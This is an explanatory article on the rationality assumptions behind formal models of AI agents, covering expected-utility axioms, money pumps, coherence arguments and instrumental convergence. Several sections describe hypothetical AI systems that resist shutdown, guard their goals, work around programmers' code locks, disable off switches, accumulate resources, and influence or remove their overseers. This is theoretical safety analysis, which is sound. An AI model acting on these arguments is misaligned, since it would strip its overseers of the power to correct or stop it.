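# Minimal rationality assumptions in formal models of AI agents

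## What a formal model assumes about an agent's rationality

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI use such models to reason about systems that don't exist yet. They specify what the agent can do, what it believes and what it wants, then try to prove that it would gather resources, resist shutdown or defer to people.

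Every proof of this kind contains a rationality assumption, a premise about how consistent the agent's choices are or how well they serve its goals, rather than about what those goals are. Some authors assume only that the agent does what it believes will achieve its goals. Others assume that it maximises expected utility, or that it finds the best possible plan in a fully specified environment. A proof covers only the agents that meet its premises. Much of the argument about AI risk therefore depends on how much rationality one may reasonably assume.

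### The parts of the model

The vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of choice in philosophy and economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The walker's options are to take it or leave it. The possible outcomes are staying dry with an umbrella to carry, getting wet, and staying dry with free hands. The outcome depends partly on the weather, and the walker has beliefs about the weather, such as a 0.6 probability of rain. The walker also has preferences among the outcomes. A choice rule selects an option based on these beliefs and preferences.

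The best-known choice rule is to maximise expected utility. The modeller gives each outcome a number, its utility, that is higher the more the agent prefers the outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. If the chance of rain is 0.6, and carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking free and dry 10, then taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker leaves it. The choice therefore depends on how large the gaps between the utilities are, as well as on the ranking.

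Decision theorists get that extra information from preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. An agent weakly prefers lottery A to lottery B if it regards A as at least as good as B. If it also weakly prefers B to A, it is indifferent between them.

Some economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the definition affects which assumptions look demanding. If preferring A just means picking A, an agent that has to pick will have a preference between any two options, but if a preference is a judgement, the agent may pick without having one.

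### From means and ends to the axioms

The usual assumptions can be ordered roughly from weak to strong, but a stronger one does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, an agent can rank every pair of options and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The first assumption is the means–ends principle, that an agent takes what it believes to be effective means to its goals. This rules out an agent that wants to stay dry, believes that only the umbrella will keep it dry, and leaves the umbrella at home for no reason. It does not settle how to trade a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes decision theories as attempts to make the principle precise by formalising what it takes for an agent's means to be consistent with its ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that expected utility theory seems to contain two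 instructions, to have consistent preferences and to prefer the means to one's ends, and that an agent may be able to follow the first without following the second.

A somewhat stronger assumption is that the agent avoids dominated strategies, which are plans that leave it worse off, by its own preferences, than another plan it could have followed. The standard illustration is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that ends in a sure loss. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), imagines a coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. The drinker starts with the one-lump cup, swaps it for three lumps, swaps that for two, and then pays a little to get the one-lump cup back.

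This works on a drinker who considers each trade separately. A drinker who uses backward induction first predicts what they would choose at each later point, then chooses now on that basis. They see that accepting the two-lump cup will lead to paying for the one-lump cup, which is worse than having three lumps, so they keep the three-lump cup and lose nothing. Gustafsson also constructs other sequences of offers that exploit the far-sighted drinker. The coherence argument, that capable agents avoid dominated strategies and must therefore be expected-utility maximisers, starts from cases like these.

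Next come four conditions, or axioms, on the preferences themselves.

- **Transitivity.** If the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. In symbols, for any probability p above 0, the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when it weakly prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C.
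- **Continuity.** If the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

Transitivity has the fewest critics of the rationality assumptions. Those critics argue that a buyer who compares one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by looks might prefer car A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome replies that a fully described option cannot become better or worse merely because the alternative has changed.

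Completeness is more controversial. It is doubtful that a rational agent must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. An agent that cannot compare them has a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option does not settle the choice, as it would if the agent were indifferent. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill its gaps without breaking the other rules.

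The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries some chance of death. The same people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars, and this feeling makes continuity look wrong when one of the outcomes is terrible.

### An agent that breaks only independence

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous challenge to independence in the early 1950s. The table gives the prizes in dollars for four lotteries, which are decided by drawing one of a hundred tickets at random. The last two columns belong to an invented agent, whose rule appears below.

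| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 | Average prize | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2,409 | 2,395 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 825 | 659 |
| L4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 816 | 654 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they would rather have 2,400 dollars for certain than risk getting nothing. The same people prefer L3 to L4, because both lotteries will probably pay nothing and L3 has the bigger prize. But L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35–100, and so do L3 and L4. Independence requires ignoring those tickets, and without them L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. An agent that satisfies independence and prefers L2 to L1 must therefore prefer L4 to L3.

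The invented agent has the popular preferences. It scores a lottery by adding 70 per cent of the average prize to 30 per cent of the average it would get if it drew twice and kept the worse prize. Because every lottery gets a single score, the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy continuity, since the score changes smoothly with the probabilities, and violate only independence.

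No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes this agent an expected-utility maximiser. Preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0), where u(x) is the utility of x dollars, but preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be less.

It is hard to call the agent foolish, because its rule belongs to a family that Buchak defends as rational, in which an agent has a risk function as well as utilities and probabilities. Other theorists keep the independence axiom by describing the outcomes differently. Getting nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars might be worse than just getting nothing, and listing it as a separate outcome removes the conflict. But this method can reconcile any pattern of choices with the axiom. To limit it, Gustafsson proposes that the modeller treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between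 them. The strength of an axiom therefore depends partly on what the modeller counts as an outcome, a choice that is easy to overlook because it comes before the axioms.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the central result about these axioms. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries A and B,

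A is weakly preferred to B exactly when Σ p_A(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_B(o) u(o),

where p_A(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery A and the sums run over all outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

An example with three holidays shows what each axiom contributes. Suppose an agent likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Cardiff utility 1 and Amsterdam utility 0. By continuity, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to the agent as Bangkok. If that gamble offers a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets utility 3/4. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing Bangkok with this gamble in a larger lottery. A coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff is then as good as a 7/8 chance of Cardiff and a 1/8 chance of Amsterdam, and its expected utility is also 7/8. Every lottery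 reduces in the same way to some chance of Cardiff, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the comparisons form a single ranking.

The theorem shows what follows if preferences meet the axioms, but it gives no reason to think that any person or machine meets them. That has to be tested by experiment, as Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) do with language models in *Sparks of Rationality*. The theorem also doesn't link the axioms to sure losses. Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that it contains no claim about dominated strategies, so anyone who wants to argue that agents who violate the axioms risk exploitation needs further premises.

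An agent whose preferences fit the axioms behaves as if it were maximising u, but it need not store u anywhere or calculate any averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection by several philosophers that the same agent fits another description, on which its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it does not maximise expected utility. One therefore needs some further reason to prefer the expected-utility description. These points hardly matter for predicting choices among the lotteries in the model, but they matter a good deal for anyone who hopes to find a utility function inside a trained AI system, or to change one.

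### Adding beliefs and rewards

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Real agents have to form their own, and modelers usually assume that they do so by Bayes' rule. When an agent learns that E is true, its new probability of H is its old probability of H and E together, divided by its old probability of E.

In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) use bets to connect this assumption with the earlier ones. Their agent judges every contract whose reward depends on what happens. It accepts a contract that cannot lose, does not accept one that is certain to lose, and accepts the sum of any contracts it would accept separately. They prove that such an agent acts as if it assigned probabilities to outcomes, accepting contracts with a positive expected reward and rejecting those with a negative one.

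To bring in learning, Sunehag and Hutter consider two horse races, the first of which is over. A bet on the second race is now equivalent to a bet on both races that pays nothing unless the first ended as it did. The agent's existing attitudes to such bets yield exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes. They then define learning as following these probabilities. We need an extra assumption about how the agent's attitudes at different times are related to conclude that it will follow them when it learns the first result.

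The strongest assumption in common use is that the agent exactly optimises reward in a Markov decision process. This process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the past affects what happens next only through the current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An exact optimiser follows a policy whose expected total reward is at least as high as that of any other policy, usually with later rewards given less weight. Markov decision processes are the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards.

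It asks for more than the four axioms do, as Pitis notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out how much more. They start with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. With only the four axioms one can always define a reward for each step, namely the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has ever happened. For a reward that depends only on the latest step they need a fifth axiom: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a step t followed by a history h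 has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step.

Some sensible agents fail this test. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it will choose whichever reward it did not get before, so that the total is always 1. This requires remembering the first reward, so no reward based on the latest step alone can produce that behaviour. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. An agent that maximises reward while keeping its expected use of some resource under a limit can violate independence instead, because a plan that exceeds the limit on its own may be acceptable if the agent randomises between it and a plan that uses less.

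### Coherence, competence and goals

Discussions of "rational" AI often conflate three kinds of premise. Coherence premises, which include the four axioms, are about how an agent's choices fit with one another. Competence premises are about how well the agent achieves its goals, and goal-content premises are about what those goals are.

The umbrella example shows that a coherent agent can still perform badly. Suppose the walker lives where it rains on most days but believes the chance of rain is 0.1. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 9, against 5 for taking it. The walker leaves it and gets soaked without violating any axiom. Conversely, a system may succeed at nearly every task people give it and still have gaps in its preferences about matters that no task has touched. Bounded regret, the assumption that an agent's success rate falls short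 of the best possible by no more than a fixed fraction, concerns competence and is stated without reference to the axioms.

AI researchers often use a formula that separates an agent's competence from its goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that a "Boltzmann-rational" agent picks option c with a probability proportional to exp(β × EU(c)), where EU(c) is the option's expected utility. The utilities describe the goal, and β describes how reliably the agent pursues it. The original walker, whose expected utility is 5 with the umbrella and 4 without it, takes the umbrella half the time if β is 0, 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 99 per cent of the time if β is 5.

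Observers can infer only the product of β and the utilities from an agent's choices. Reversing the sign of both leaves every choice probability the same, so an agent that reliably pursues a goal is indistinguishable from one that has the opposite goal and reliably acts against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that a preference for simpler explanations does not remove the ambiguity. Inferring an agent's goals from its behavior always requires some assumption about its competence.

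None of the axioms restricts goals in the everyday sense. An agent can satisfy all of them whether it wants to cure diseases, cause them or count blades of grass. An argument from the axioms to a claim about dangerous behaviour therefore also needs a premise about goals, even if only that the claim holds for most goals. Exact optimisation in a Markov decision process combines all three kinds of premise: the form of the reward imposes coherence, "exact" means perfect competence, and the particular reward function is the goal.

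### What a weaker premise costs

A theorem about agents has the form "every agent that satisfies P will do Q". If P is weaker, more agents satisfy it. The theorem has to hold for all of them, so Q usually has to be weaker too.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, drop completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They show that, under fairly general conditions, an agent that satisfies the remaining axioms has a set of utility functions instead of a single one. It weakly prefers A to B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. When the functions disagree, the agent does not rank A and B, and the model cannot predict its choice without an additional rule. Buchak's theory relaxes independence instead. In her theory, an agent's utilities and beliefs no longer determine its choices among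 gambles, so predicting them also requires knowing its risk function.

Dropping the continuity axiom allows an agent to have ranked goals. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent satisfying the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, except that each utility may be a list of numbers instead of one number. The agent compares the first entries and uses each later entry only to break a tie in the earlier ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) applies this to an agent that puts safety before everything else. This agent ranks a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome below every safe lottery. A proof therefore fails for this agent if it relies on the agent accepting a small enough risk in return for some benefit.

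Weakening an assumption can also sacrifice few results, because the original proof assumed more than it needed. Shakerinava and colleagues extend ranked goals to Markov decision processes by using lists of rewards instead of single numbers. They find that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards, whereas those properties fail for agents that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another.

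## The view that advanced AI should be modelled as maximising expected utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known reasons for modelling advanced AI as maximising expected utility. They argued that a capable enough system will come to behave as if it had a utility function, even if it wasn't designed with one, because other ways of choosing waste things the system values.

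### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that systems able to redesign themselves converge on the kind of agent von Neumann described in his work on economics. He developed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and outlined it in a ten-minute conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

Omohundro's talk starts by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This weak assumption is close to the means–ends principle, and it covers both neural networks and theorem provers.

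Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. A better algorithm improves its performance for the rest of its existence, so self-improvement is useful for almost any goal. It is also risky, because a change that subtly alters the goal could make the system act against its present goal for just as long. The system therefore has reason to study its own workings first and make its goal explicit. If programmers lock it out of its own code, Omohundro expects it to look for a way around the lock, perhaps by building a second program to do the modified computation.

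A system with several goals also has to weigh them against each other. A robot that plays both chess and checkers must decide how much each game is worth relative to the other, and a utility function can record those weights. Omohundro then appeals to what he calls the expected utility theorem. He states that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, using probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, or it will be open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values.

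Competitors profit from a firm's irrational habits, and rival species exploit each other's weaknesses, so economic competition and evolution both tend to make agents more rational. But this pressure acts only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. A self-improving AI can search its own design for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and repair them when the repair doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro concludes that the limit of this process is a rational economic agent.

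From there he derives the "drives", his word for tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. A chess robot will protect its utility function, since a future version that valued something else would play less chess. It will try to stop people from switching it off, since it can't play chess when it is off. It will also gather space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal, and its goal includes no concern for anyone it hurts in the process.

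Omohundro allows three exceptions to the claim that an agent will protect its utility function. An agent might change the function if the function assigns value to its own contents, or if storing it takes up too much memory. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent might change the function to deter an enemy. The agent gives itself a real preference for retaliating even when doing so harms it, and reveals that preference to make its threat credible.

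### The money pump, with prices

Omohundro illustrates wasted resources with a traveller who has circular preferences among cities. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, adds taxi fares to the example. The traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to whichever city they prefer to the one they are in.

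| Ride | From | To | Fare | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Berkeley | San Francisco | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | San Francisco | San Jose | $50 | $100 |
| 3 | San Jose | Berkeley | $50 | $150 |

After three rides the traveller is back in Berkeley with $150 less. Staying at home would have left them in the same place with the money unspent, so the trip is a dominated strategy. The same preferences allow a second lap, which would bring the loss to $300, and a lower fare would only slow the loss.

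No utilities fit these preferences, because San Jose would need a higher number than San Francisco, San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley, and Berkeley a higher number than San Jose. The example assumes that the traveller consistently prefers more money to less, since otherwise the fares would not count as a loss. It also assumes that the traveller considers one ride at a time, like the short-sighted coffee drinker in Gustafsson's example.

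### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, begins with a sceptic's question about why an AI would care which formalism is popular among academics. He answers that an agent whose behaviour does not fit the formalism must be giving up something it wants.

He imagines Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Buying the machine instead of the transplant would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. To rule out every such improvement, Robert has to spend as if a life had a single price. He might, for example, accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject everything that costs more, leaving aside options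 too large for his budget. He need not have such a figure in mind, and may find the idea offensive.

Robert might instead value some lives more than others, in which case the total number saved no longer measures how well he has done. Yudkowsky addresses this with an example about trading fruit. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three, so her trades were a mistake however much she likes oranges, provided that she likes apples at all.

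He extends the reasoning to probabilities. Suppose someone gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. In exchange for one apple, they are offered 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept and are certain to lose a fifth of an apple. If their weights for all possible outcomes instead add up to only 0.9, they will refuse to swap one apple for a guaranteed 1.1, because they value the offer at 0.99.

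For independence, he uses a version of Allais's problem. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Someone with both preferences faces a coin toss. On heads they get nothing. On tails they get the sure $1 million if a switch is set to A, or the 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is set to B.

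The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A offers a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B offers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A is now a sure million, and they pay another penny to move it back. If it lands heads, they have spent the first penny for nothing. Leaving the switch alone would have been better in both cases.

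Yudkowsky offers these as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. His confidence rests on a large family of theorems that seem to him to point to the same structure. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* lists several, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Yudkowsky regards Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for weighting utilities by probabilities. It shows that, given a set of possible worlds and a utility function, any undominated strategy for acting on observations matches the behaviour of an agent that starts with some probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. Expected utility has academic competitors, but in Yudkowsky's view none has comparable support.

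### The coherence argument in premises

Real machines have too little computing power to be perfectly coherent. Arbital gives the example of an agent that assigns a low probability to a mathematical claim. When the agent is then asked about the claim together with a lemma that helps to prove it, it sees the proof and assigns the pair a higher probability than it gave the claim alone, although two statements together can't be more probable than either one of them.

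Yudkowsky's conclusion is about how advanced AI will look to people. If humans can predict that an agent will waste resources in some way, an agent more capable than humans can presumably find the same flaw and remove it. Mistakes too subtle for humans to see may remain, but humans cannot use them to make predictions.

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
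2. Any AI capable enough to matter will have gone through strong and general optimisation.
3. Such optimisation removes the dominated strategies that people could predict and that cost enough to be worth removing.
4. If people cannot predict any costly dominated strategy in an agent's behaviour, they should reason about the agent as if it had none.
5. Therefore, people should model any AI capable enough to matter as an expected-utility maximiser.

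The money pump and the examples with Robert and Alice support premise 1, which critics dispute mainly because of agents with preferential gaps. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński give two independent reasons for premise 2: the practical ways of building a powerful agent tend to involve strong optimisation, and a powerful agent would probably apply such optimisation to itself. For premise 3, it is enough that the agent, its programmers or its training process registers the lost $150 as a loss, even if nobody cares about rationality as such.

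Arbital also acknowledges some loopholes. An agent may keep an inconsistency that never leaves it worse off. Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power, and then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. There could also be an undiscovered theory of choice that is better than expected utility. For these reasons the article advises developers not to rely on a system becoming coherent to make it safe unless they have other safeguards.

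### Grace's weaker version

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defends a more modest conclusion. She argues that the axioms need not hold exactly, but that incoherence puts an agent at a disadvantage, which creates an incentive to reduce it. This could happen in three ways: the agent may reform its own preferences, its makers or the selection process behind it may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace works through the first and expects the other two to be similar.

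Grace is replying to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who pointed out that any behaviour fits some utility function. She accepts this, but argues that coherence also depends on what happens inside the agent. In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes the user can't attend.

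If the program prefers its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. This is true even though an observer could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour, by saying that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

Grace also expects the change to make agents more goal-directed, in the ordinary sense of working towards the same outcomes across different situations. An agent with no settled view on buying a red ball when the price is anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a value of twelve than to develop a taste for a particular sequence of trades. It will then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates three chief executives with different plans, each of whom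 undoes some of the others' work.

The pressures on an agent to become coherent may be weak. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention, and the resulting change must be towards coherence. Grace notes that humans still violate expected utility theory in Allais's choice problems after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument therefore gives the likely direction of change for systems that have something like preferences, but not how far they will change.

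### The practical case

Researchers also have reasons to use the model that do not depend on the coherence argument. It is tractable because one utility function and one set of probabilities rank all the options, so the modeller can calculate which is best. Preferential gaps would leave some choices undetermined.

Expected-utility maximisation is also a standard model. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a discussion paper in economics, treats it as a perspective that economics and AI share. Maximising expected reward, the usual aim in reinforcement learning, is a special case. Safety researchers who adopt the assumption can use methods and results from both fields.

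Finally, the axioms do not restrict goals, so researchers can prove theorems about expected-utility maximisers in general without guessing the goals of systems that nobody has built.

### Safety results that assume expected utility

Several well-known results in AI safety assume expected-utility maximisation or a special case of it. If advanced AI does not fit this model, applying any of these results to it requires a further argument.

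- **Resource acquisition.** Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn Omohundro's informal claims into a mathematical model of an agent that maximises a utility function.
- **Goal preservation.** Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, ask whether utility-maximising agents that can rewrite their own source code would change their goals.
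- **Power-seeking.** The best-known theorems concern policies that are exactly optimal in a Markov decision process.
- **Shutdown.** Early formal work on the problem looked for a utility function that would give an expected-utility maximiser no incentive either to prevent people from pressing its off switch or to make them press it.
- **Deference.** In the off-switch game, a robot is unsure what a person wants and may let the person switch it off because their decision is informative. The robot chooses by maximising the person's expected utility, given its own uncertainty about what that utility is.

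## The view that a minimal assumption is enough

Some researchers think that the main conclusions about advanced AI don't require an assumption as strong as expected-utility maximisation. One approach is to assume only the means–ends principle. Another is to assume that the agent succeeds at a wide range of tasks, without specifying how it makes its choices. An argument from either premise could apply to agents that have preferential gaps or violate independence.

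### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives three ways to predict the behaviour of a system far more intelligent than people. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, they can expect it to pursue that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. Without either kind of knowledge, one can still ask which intermediate aims would help with almost any goal.

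Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things, such as survival, make an agent more likely to achieve almost any goal, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. The thesis refers to goals and the chances of achieving them, but it uses no utility function, ranking of lotteries or any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Bostrom also uses a thin notion of intelligence, meaning roughly skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. He illustrates it with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a person who cares about pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. This person would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Some philosophers would call that preference irrational, but the person could still plan flawlessly around it, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that kind of skill.

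The thesis combines a claim about the world, that survival is useful for most goals, with a claim about agents, that most intelligent ones will try to survive. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in naming the two claims separately. Only the step from the first claim to the second needs a rationality assumption. The means–ends principle is enough for that step if the agent also notices that survival is useful, which Bostrom thinks is more likely the more intelligent the agent is.

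### Self-preservation from the means–ends principle

The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. For example, a robot might have ten minutes to fetch a cup of coffee, and a person might switch it off on the way.

1. The robot has a goal that takes time to achieve.
2. It believes that it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running.
3. It believes that some available action, such as taking a different corridor, would make it more likely to keep running and would cost nothing it cares about.
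4. It takes what it believes to be effective means to its goals.
5. Therefore it will take the different corridor, or do something else that works at least as well.

Only premise 4 is a rationality assumption. Premise 1 describes the goal, and premises 2 and 3 describe the robot's beliefs. The robot only has to favour a higher chance of success when everything else is equal. It does not have to rank every pair of options, assign a value to every risk, or care about its own survival.

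Premise 2 can fail if a second robot would finish the job just as well, because the first then has no reason to protect itself. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself and move between machines, so an advanced program may place little value on any particular copy as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

Premise 3 also assumes a lot. Suppose the robot also wants to avoid upsetting people, and taking the other corridor would upset the person at the switch. That corridor gives it a better chance of delivering the coffee, but the means–ends principle doesn't determine how to weigh this against upsetting someone. If the robot has a preferential gap between the two plans, it can walk past the switch without violating the principle. To predict that it will avoid the switch, we need to know how it weighs its goals or assume that it has only one.

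It is also unclear what counts as effective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an instrumentally rational person adopts suitable means to their ends. Suppose the robot has a 10 per cent chance of delivering the coffee if it stands still, 80 per cent if it sets off at once and 90 per cent if it disables the switch first. Setting off at once looks suitable, so we can conclude that the robot will disable the switch only if we assume the stricter principle that it takes the most effective means available.

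Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the accounts philosophers have offered, including those based on raising probabilities, do not support the argument.

### *The Veto Variable*

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives a recent version of the argument. People can stop or redirect an AI system, and Clark calls this power a veto. Let X* be how far the agent expects to achieve its goal if people never use the veto, v the probability that they use it, and L the average loss to the goal when they do. The agent's expected attainment is then

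X* − vL.

If X* is 0.9, v is 0.2 and L is 0.5, the agent expects to attain 0.8. Reducing v to 0.1 raises this to 0.85. The calculation is the same for any goal with these figures, so Clark can argue about one goal at a time. Other power-seeking results concern what happens for most goals. They include results for retargetable decision procedures, which can be redirected to different outcomes by changing a parameter. Critics such as Gallow can question the probability distribution over possible goals that those arguments use, but Clark's argument doesn't use one.

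It does have several other conditions:

- **The goal must depend on the agent.** It has to require the agent to keep operating with the same objective. An agent that could start an irreversible process and then leave does not qualify.
- **The goal must not consist in human welfare.** Clark treats such goals separately, because an agent with one would defeat its own purpose by destroying humanity, although it might still try to manage the people who can overrule it.
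- **Other things must stay equal.** If v rises because milder critics have joined the overseers, the average loss L may fall by enough to reduce vL.
- **The agent must expect no benefit from intervention.** An agent can be sure of its goal and still know that it makes mistakes. If it expects people to catch them, L may be negative, and the agent will want more oversight.

Clark concedes that, with these conditions in place, the claim is "nearly analytic". It also gives only the direction of the incentive, and Clark grants that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". In the example, the agent gains 0.05 by halving v. If it would lose 0.06 in doing so, perhaps because a failed attempt would provoke people into intervening, it does better to comply. Clark considers three alternatives to compliance: becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers and removing them.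 The agent's choice depends on how much it would lose by pursuing each. If people already have little reason to intervene, the agent has little to gain from any of them.

Clark's formal argument assumes more than it may seem to: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. These assumptions let the agent combine probabilities and losses into one figure. Clark states that the argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences, including those that Thornley proposes to build so that they will not resist shutdown.

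The central claim requires a weaker assumption than the axioms when the agent either achieves its goal or fails. Expected attainment is then the probability of success, so the agent only has to prefer a higher probability to a lower one. The axioms matter once the agent must weigh the benefit of weakening the veto against disadvantages of other kinds.

### Goal preservation and the timing problem

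Bostrom applies the same reasoning to goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. For software that can switch bodies, he considers preserving goals more fundamental than survival. His exceptions overlap with Omohundro's. In one, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals with it.

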